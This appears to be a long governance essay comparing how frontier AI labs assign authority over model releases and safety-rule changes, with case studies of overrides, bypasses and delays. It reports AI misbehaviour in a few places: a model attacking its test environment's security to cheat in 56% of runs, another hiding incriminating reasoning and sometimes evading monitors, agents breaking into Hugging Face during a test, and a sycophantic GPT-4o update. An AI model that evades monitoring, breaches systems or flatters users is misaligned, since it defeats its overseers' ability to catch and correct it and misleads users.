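OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also covers manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model.

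The new framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. The company must also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable developments would undermine that reasoning. A director could ask every quarter whether any of those developments has happened. But OpenAI did not name a new person to decide what is acceptable. The framework refers readers to Appendix B, which leaves the decision with the chief executive.

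The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, now oversee these risks for European purposes. OpenAI doesn't say whether they can stop a European release against the chief executive's wishes. A parent company can usually replace the directors of a subsidiary it owns, so a founder or investor should not count them as an independent check without seeing the subsidiary's own documents.

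The document also gives safety staff a formal role in changing the rules. The SAG, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives can each propose an update. OpenAI's lawyers run the process and present material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", which falls short of a right to approve them. OpenAI publishes the changes within 30 days, so a change could be in force for a month before outsiders learn of it.

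### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July, and this was still the newest version listed on the company's policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The policy centres on a regular Risk Report rather than on individual launches. The company publishes the report every three to six months, covering every publicly available model and some that only employees use. Anthropic's experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then together "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

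Anthropic can also release a model between two reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of the new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so that officer should have a say in these releases too.

The policy appears to require both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree, which would give the officer a veto. But Anthropic doesn't explain how to resolve a disagreement between them, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. If the chief executive has that power, the veto depends on the officer's willingness to risk being fired.

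Co-founders Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan were the first two people to serve as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Both are members of Founder LLC, and a co-founder with a vote there can refuse the chief executive more safely than an ordinary employee could. But two founders who have worked together for years may share the same optimism about a model. When a co-founder holds the post, the rule gives only founders a vote on the decision.

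Other safety staff at Anthropic advise, as they do at OpenAI, but at Anthropic their advice is more certain to reach the board. After approving a Risk Report, the two executives must promptly send the board and the trust their decisions, the report and the internal feedback on it. Directors can then see which objections the executives set aside, though only after the executives have decided.

### When the board and the trust must approve

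Anthropic's policy adds a requirement when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead: both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy calls this kind of argument marginal risk analysis. For instance, a lab might concede that its model would help attackers, but argue that releasing it would add little danger because a competitor's model already helps them almost as much.

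In this situation the trustees can refuse consent themselves, without going through the directors they elect. This is a sensible place for the check, because any lab can argue at any time that others are doing it anyway, and the argument becomes more tempting as competition intensifies. OpenAI has a similar escape clause with different conditions. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, provided it publicly acknowledges the change, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. OpenAI doesn't require its board to approve the change.

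It matters a great deal who decides whether competitors play a "major role" in the case for going ahead. Anthropic's policy gives judgment calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer and doesn't assign this question to the board or the trust. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote by the trustees could argue for going ahead on the grounds that the model's own risk is low. Directors can guard against this by asking, for each report, whether the executives would still go ahead if no competitor existed.

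Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare that a report meets the redaction test. The reviewers see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days and hopes, but does not promise, to move towards receiving them before the board and the trust review the report.

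### Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

Several of these protections begin only once Anthropic concludes that a model is "highly capable", so whoever reaches that conclusion has considerable power. A model is highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research, meaning it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

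In July 2026 Anthropic was close to this threshold, which is meant to catch runaway acceleration. On 8 July it revised the definition to exclude a case that had caused argument inside the company, in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic reasoned that a level trend isn't a sign of coming runaway acceleration. That is a fair reason, and nothing suggests that the company changed the definition to avoid a particular result. But the change narrowed the threshold a week before 15 July, the date of the models that outside reviewers would later assess.

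METR, which had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the report's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace, just under the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

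Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in existing ones. The day before the disclosure, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which said it did not believe the model had crossed the threshold but called that judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

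It is hard to work out which rules apply, because compulsory outside review depends on whether a particular model is highly capable, and Anthropic had announced that the threshold was met without naming a model that met it. The company was still "evaluating the implications". It deserves some credit for its caution in not waiting for proof that would have arrived late. Even so, Anthropic wrote the definition, made the finding and will decide what follows from it, and outsiders can't see the forecasts behind the finding.

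### The right to change the rules

The invented lab's model broke into seven test systems, above the limit of five, and the chief executive overruled the safety lead to launch it. The chief executive could instead have raised the limit to eight. The model would still have launched that Thursday, but there would have been no record of an override.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive can decide on releases and on changes to the framework itself. The Safety Advisory Group first reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders therefore can't loosen the policy without a majority of the directors. The board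 can overrule the trust on a change, but the directors doing so would include some the trust had elected and could replace.

Under Anthropic's arrangement, only the two executives have an express right to propose a change, so a trustee or safety researcher who wants tighter rules has to persuade one of them or get the board to use its general authority over the company. OpenAI's newer framework is better in this respect because its safety heads can propose updates directly.

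Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes, such as the trust's new rights over external review, strengthened outside control, while others weakened it slightly. Since July, for example, the company has had to give the fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. It publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and lists the changes, so outsiders can see where it has loosened its commitments.

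Neither company requires a waiting period before a rule change can benefit a pending release. A small lab could add this protection with a single sentence saying that any change that loosens a rule takes effect after 60 days and does not apply to models already in testing. The founders could still change their minds about what is safe, but they couldn't loosen a rule just before a launch to let that model through.

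### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

The largest rule change at either company came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The original version, from September 2023, set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

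The commitment had softened somewhat before 2026. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level if a model needed the next level of safeguards and the company could not introduce them at once. Version 3.0 went much further by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone.

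Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Once its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer show that the danger was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the danger was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other labs to act, but the unclear evidence persuaded few people, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

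Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

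These points rest on an argument about competition. If a careful lab stops while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. On this view, a promise to stop even if others continue could oblige Anthropic to do harm.

Anthropic kept two commitments to delay, both of which depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one,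 can make a strong case for the model's safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose that Anthropic has a highly capable model, a careful competitor is two months behind and a careless one is three months behind. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a secure lead doesn't apply because both competitors are too close, and its commitment to delay to match its competitors doesn't apply because one of them is careless. A founder would be under the most pressure to launch in a close race like this.

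Critics can fairly object that a promise to pause is useful mainly in that situation, because a company doesn't need a rule to make it wait when waiting has no downside. The uncertainty over test results is also a weaker reason than it first appears. It made it harder for Anthropic to convince others, but the company could still restrain itself, and it had done so before by introducing the stronger safeguards whenever it was unsure.

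The argument about competition also assumes that Anthropic's progress does not push its competitors to move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but maintains that a leading lab can lead others to adopt better practices (Amodei, 2026). If the acceleration is large, a pause by Anthropic alone would do more good than the company allowed for. Nobody has measured either effect well, so the disagreement is largely about how far to trust the company's judgment.

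A commitment that depends on competitors also ties Anthropic's standards to theirs. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a wider critique of the company, that the best available option can still be insufficient. A lab could match every competitor's safeguards and still release a model that none of them should have built.

In Anthropic's defence, the old promise was never as firm as it sounded, since the company could always amend its own policy. Announcing the change openly was better than leaving the promise in place and interpreting it so loosely that it no longer bound the company. Since April 2026 the policy has also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It used that freedom in November, when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training its next frontier model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines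 AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

The change shifts the burden of argument to the safety lead. Under the original rule, an executive who wanted to continue without the required safeguards had to break a public commitment or ask the board to change it. Now, except where the two remaining commitments apply, the safety lead has to persuade the executives to stop, and they may refuse.

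### How other labs divide the decision

Few labs describe these rights as fully as OpenAI and Anthropic. Co-founder Demis Hassabis still leads Google DeepMind, but Alphabet owns it. As of February 2025, the lab's framework allowed the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level only after an "appropriate corporate governance function" had judged its safety case adequate. The framework named three internal councils that might review the company's response to such a model, but did not specify who could overrule them.

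xAI took a different approach in its August 2025 framework, before SpaceX acquired it. It planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers and set numerical conditions for deployment. One required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests in restricted areas such as weapons. A number can restrain a founder without naming anyone to enforce it, because anybody who sees the test results can tell whether the model passed. But xAI chose both the number and the test, and did not name anyone with the power to stop a launch that failed it.

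Naver, the South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk management committee. Staff discuss risks at a specialist centre, and a working group chooses which ones to send to the directors. The group has considerable authority because the directors can decide only on what reaches them. Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, returned as chair of the board in 2025, so giving a decision to the board doesn't necessarily take it away from the founder.

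Magic is a small start-up that builds AI for writing software. Under its 2024 policy, engineers had to tell the company's leaders and the board immediately if a model passed a set score on coding tests. Magic would then test the model for dangerous capabilities, and would halt development if those tests weren't ready. Raising the score required the board's approval, with advice from outside experts, so the founders could not do it alone. Magic didn't specify who would approve a release.

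| Lab | Who advises | Who decides on a release | Who can reverse it | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Chief executive, after advice from the SAG; the board can reverse |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust too if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Nobody named | Board, after consulting the trust |
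| Google DeepMind (2025) | Nobody named | An internal governance body | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners for each danger | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Naver (2024) | Specialist centre and working group | Board or its risk committee | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Magic (2024) | Engineers and outside advisers | Nobody named | Nobody named | Board, for the test thresholds |
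| Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence | No framework in METR's 2025 count | – | – | – |

Where a lab names nobody, ordinary company law fills the gap, which helps little if the founder controls the board.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has made the most detailed comparison of these documents. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), its researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the leaders could have improved considerably by adopting one another's practices.

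SaferAI also found that almost none of the companies specified the level of capability at which they would pause development, though several promise to stop. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0, so it doesn't reflect the dropped commitment. The overall scores are a poor guide to founder control, because a lab can earn marks for careful testing even if its chief executive is free to ignore the results. A director or investor would learn more from the governance scores and the clauses behind them.

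A job candidate at a lab with no published framework can ask who approved the last release, whether anyone objected, and whose agreement the founder would have needed to launch despite objections. A lab of twenty people may have good answers that it hasn't written down. But if the founder needed nobody's agreement, publishing a framework won't change much unless it gives somebody else a vote.

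## When leaders overrode safety staff and when they held back

Most of the written rules give one or two executives the final say on a release. It is harder to find out how they have used this power, because labs seldom publish the objections they reject. Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, and much of it emerged in April and May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial in Oakland, California.

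In an override, a leader hears a safety objection and goes ahead anyway. In a bypass, the lab releases the model before anyone has asked the reviewers. In a rushed review, the reviewers give an answer but have too little time to check it. These problems need different remedies, although people often describe any of them as ignoring safety. A veto can stop an override, but reviewers can't veto a launch they don't know about, and if they have only a week for a month's work, they may miss the problems that would justify a veto.

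The trial produced sworn evidence, which is rare in this field, but it came from a dispute between rivals. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now controls a competing lab, xAI. His lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI leaders to attack Sam Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), so they had a strong incentive to choose the episodes that made Altman look worst. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict doesn't show who told the truth about safety reviews, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

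### When nobody asked the reviewers

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, a review committee separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In a 2023 paper for the British government, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared documents for the committee on the risks they had found and how they had tested for them, sometimes with results from outside evaluators. Helen Toner, who was an OpenAI director at the time, later testified that the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

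OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In between, Microsoft tried the model on users in India through Bing before the committee had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described the test to the court. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model itself posed no great risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

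The evidence that this test took place is strong. Microsoft at first denied to the *New York Times* in 2024 that its Indian tests had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that they had. It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI agreed to the test beforehand. From what is known, a business partner bypassed the review, and OpenAI's founders did not overrule anyone. A small lab that lets a large customer run its model on the customer's own servers faces the same risk. The lab can require its approval for each new use in the contract, but it would still have to detect any breach.

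Altman's part in the affair came after the test, when he did not tell OpenAI's directors about it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. By Hagey's account, a director heard about the test only because an employee mentioned it after a board meeting. Altman had also told the directors that winter that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey relied on insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman. The summary doesn't say whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval, so the story is better evidence that the directors had wrong information than that anyone bypassed the committee a second time.

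The directors knew even less about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her saying she was used to the board "not being ... informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis at the trial, but her account agrees with Toner's. In OpenAI's defence, ChatGPT ran on a model closely related to ones developers could already use, and few people at the company expected it to attract much attention. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they had no agreed list of launches he had to tell them about first.

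The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is the most serious of these cases because it concerns what a chief executive said to get round a review. OpenAI announced the model, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true, she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the safety board reviewed the model. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reported this testimony without naming the model. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, identified it as GPT-4 Turbo,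 according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review at all, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Molo asked David Schizer, a non-profit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, however the model turned out. His answer is useful to a director deciding how seriously to take a false claim of exemption, but it is not evidence of what happened. Murati, who was there, said under oath that the review took place, so the attempt to bypass it failed.

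Murati's testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She called her criticism of him "completely management related". She would probably have said neither if she were trying to damage him. Her evidence is also consistent with Altman having simply misunderstood something a lawyer told him.

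A simple check worked here because Murati was senior enough to question the chief executive's account. She asked the person whose authority Altman had cited, and she could send the model for review herself. An engineer four levels down with the same doubt might have done neither. OpenAI has since given its Safety Advisory Group the job of deciding whether its framework covers a doubtful case, so a chief executive who claims an exemption today should be able to point to that group's decision.

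### When the reviewers had too little time

In December 2023 OpenAI published a framework under which executives would make safety decisions and the board could reverse them, Anna Tong of Reuters reported at the time. GPT-4o, which could talk with users aloud and respond to images, was the first major model OpenAI released under the framework, in the spring of 2024.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference for developers. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the model's safety, according to Fortune (2024), which cited unnamed sources. The *Washington Post* had reported in July that the company squeezed the tests into about a week and sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A spokeswoman told the paper that OpenAI had not cut corners, though she admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the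 team that ran the tests said there had been enough time to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

OpenAI has given a more reassuring account to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, reporting that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because the outsiders tested snapshots from different stages of training, while the staff's final tests had to cover something close to the finished model. A clean result on a March snapshot is useful, but further training can change how a model behaves, so somebody has to repeat the important tests at the end.

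The consequences are disputed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the safety staff had worked from incomplete data, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In a report that August, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, and the framework permitted releasing medium-risk models. Nobody has shown that the short schedule led to serious harm.

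The GPT-4o review was therefore rushed. The testers did their work and approved the release, and no public evidence suggests that any of them formally recommended a delay. A veto would not have changed much, because the testers had found nothing in nine days that would justify using it. A rule setting a minimum number of days between a model's final version and its launch would have helped them. Without such a rule, whoever picks the launch date also decides how much the reviewers can find out. OpenAI's leadership picked the date for GPT-4o, and a competitor's conference may have influenced the choice.

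### When leaders heard the objection

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, who then numbered about 500 million a week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The new version's standard test results had looked good, and in a trial on a small share of users, people had seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had to weigh the good results against a concern that the testers could not quantify. It launched the new version and later described this as the wrong call. The *New York Times* reported in November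 2025 that the doubts had come from the team responsible for the model's manner, and that the new version had made users more likely to come back.

This is the clearest documented override at a leading lab, and the evidence for it is good, since a company has little reason to invent its own mistake. The override was mild, however. The testers had expressed doubts but, so far as OpenAI reported, had not demanded a halt. Flattery was also far below the level of harm that the Preparedness Framework covers, so no written rule required a delay.

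OpenAI then began requiring explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch, with problems such as deception and unreliability treated as reasons to block it. It also committed to blocking launches based on human judgment even when the measurements look good. This second change directly addresses what went wrong, because safety staff often notice a problem before they can measure it. When only numbers count as evidence, the side with more of them has the advantage, and that is usually the product team. However, OpenAI did not say who would give the approval, and a tester who senses a problem still has to convince that decision-maker.

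Several lawsuits allege that manipulative conversations with ChatGPT worsened users' mental health, and some of those users reportedly died by suicide. The lawsuits concern ChatGPT more broadly, not just its behavior over three days in April 2025. According to Bizz Buzz, Musk suggested in a September 2025 deposition that the incidents strengthened his case against OpenAI, and he defended the safety of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

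Over the New Year of 2026, people used Grok to produce very large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and some of children. CNN reported in January, citing unnamed sources, that Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive censorship of Grok. He had reportedly objected to restrictions on its image generator at a meeting some weeks before the scandal. Three members of xAI's small safety team left around the same time.

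xAI replied to journalists' questions with an automatic message that accused the traditional media of lying. Musk wrote on X that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had produced, and that anyone who used it to make illegal material would face the consequences. In the middle of January the company stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. When critics said in February that xAI no longer had a working safety team, Musk answered that safety was everyone's job there, and dismissed safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to calm outsiders.

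Musk had a point about powerless safety departments, but if safety is everyone's job and nobody has a recognised right to stop a release, an employee who objects is only disagreeing with the owner. xAI's terms of use already banned pornographic images of real people and any sexual images of children, but those rules applied to users and did not specify how strong the product's filters had to be. xAI's August 2025 framework did not specify this either, because it dealt mainly with catastrophes such as biological weapons attacks.

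The evidence about Musk's own decisions is weaker than the evidence against Altman. It comes from unnamed people and describes general resistance to restrictions, not a documented case of Musk rejecting an objection to a particular launch. The trial added little. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, and he did not know what "safety cards" were when a lawyer asked him about them. (Labs publish safety test results in documents usually called system cards.) An OpenAI employee testified that Musk once called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over AI safety. Campbell agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that OpenAI's approach was better than xAI's, though she called this a "speculative opinion". None of this shows what Musk decided about Grok's images or when,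 though a safety lead considering a job at xAI might reasonably take it as a warning about the atmosphere there.

### Decisions to hold back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, but did not release it until March 2023. Dario Amodei and his colleagues had worried that a release would set off a race to build more powerful systems. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the same month as the release, Anthropic said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first and had begun offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Amodei told *Time* in 2024 that he suspected the decision to wait was right but that it was not clear-cut.

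No public evidence suggests that safety staff had to press for this delay. The founders were worried themselves, and no published rule applied, because Anthropic did not issue its first Responsible Scaling Policy until September 2023. This account comes from Anthropic, which gave it afterwards, though the dates fit. The delay probably did serious harm to Anthropic's business, since OpenAI took most of the early market. It did not prevent the race, which ChatGPT started in November 2022. People who think a careful lab should slow down even if others won't can cite the case as proof that it's possible, but the race that followed also lends support to the view that such restraint is futile.

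Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude was easier in 2022 than it would be now, because the company had no large customer base waiting for the model and its computing bills were much smaller. A founder who wants to stay free to delay a release has to protect that freedom when signing contracts.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model too good at breaking into computer systems. It gave the model to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic said in its report on the model that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The executives were therefore using their own discretion, and could have released the model generally without breaking the policy.

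Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to advertise the model, since calling a product too powerful to sell makes it sound impressive. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. That makes the caution look reasonable, even if it also served as publicity. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given the company about two months to build those safeguards.

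OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is the example with the clearest dates. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, the upper threshold in its framework. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI was prudent to apply the framework's rule on safeguards during development before it was sure that Astra was Critical.

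Part of the slowdown was due to a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it strengthened its training systems. It paused some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

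OpenAI published some evidence that the time had been useful. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs with its safeguards off, and Astra never did. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

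OpenAI also released Astra with a risk it had measured but not removed. The company relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argued that these results came largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. It released the model with more monitoring than before, although some of that monitoring depends on the reasoning that had become less revealing. Within a month, the company's leaders had delayed Astra over one danger and then released it despite another. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*,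 Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the same week.

The SSC, the board's safety committee, has the power to delay a release, and a first Critical model is the most obvious occasion for it to get involved. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention the committee or name the person who decided to slow down and later to launch, so a reader can't tell whether the SSC asked for the delay, approved the release or only received a report. This is a serious gap for an investor or regulator, because a delay that the chief executive chose would show only that he was willing to wait on that occasion, not that the committee could make him wait.

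### Why the public cases are a biased sample

| Case | What happened | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Bypass | Staff, afterwards | Microsoft | Sworn testimony and Microsoft's admission |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Attempted bypass | Mira Murati | Murati, who sent it for review | Sworn testimony |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Rushed review | Some safety staff | OpenAI's leadership | Unnamed sources, partly confirmed by the company |
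| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Override, later reversed | Expert testers | OpenAI, nobody named | The company's own account |
| Grok's images, 2025–26 | Reported resistance to restrictions | Not established | Elon Musk, reportedly | Unnamed sources |
| First Claude, 2022 | Delay of nearly a year | Anthropic's founders | Anthropic's founders | The company's own account |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted release | Nobody named | Anthropic, nobody named | The company's own account |
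| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Delay of 27 days | Nobody named | OpenAI, nobody named | The company's own account |

No safety team in these cases used a formal right to stop a release against a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. Murati came closest, but she was a senior executive sending a model for review and did not need to block it. As far as outsiders can tell, the leaders who held back were worried themselves. Written rules settled few of the cases. They had the most influence in the case of Astra, where OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in advance and then found that a model might have reached it.

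Public reports can make it look as if leaders override safety staff more often than they do. When an objection succeeds, there is usually no victim, leak or lawsuit, and the company may not want customers to know how close it came to releasing something dangerous. Suppose that over several years a lab's safety team objects to 20 launches. The leaders accept 16 of the objections and quietly fix the problems, but override the other four. If two of those four reach the press, an outsider who knows of no other objections may think the leaders always ignore their safety staff, when they did so one time in five.

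Companies also choose which of their delays to announce. A delay that makes a lab look responsible or its model look powerful is good publicity, while one caused by an embarrassing failure may appear only as a later launch date. Many overrides also stay hidden, partly because most testers sign confidentiality agreements and have no public platform such as a podcast. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4, took his worries about the testing to one of OpenAI's directors, who had not tried the model, and the company then dropped him from the programme. Outsiders know this because he wrote about it a year later in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*.

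Comparisons between labs have the same problem. OpenAI has had a boardroom crisis and a trial in which its former leaders testified about safety reviews. Anthropic has had neither, so outsiders know about its internal disagreements mostly from what it has chosen to publish. Anthropic may well be more restrained than OpenAI, as the public cases suggest, but comparing one company's court testimony with the other's announcements can't establish that.

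A director is better placed than an outsider to ask for a list of every launch in the past year that anyone on the safety team questioned, along with what they asked for and what the company did. The list should include objections that people withdrew and launches for which the team had less time than it requested. If the safety team has no such list, it can start one with the next release and write a few lines each time.

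## Setting and protecting a safety budget

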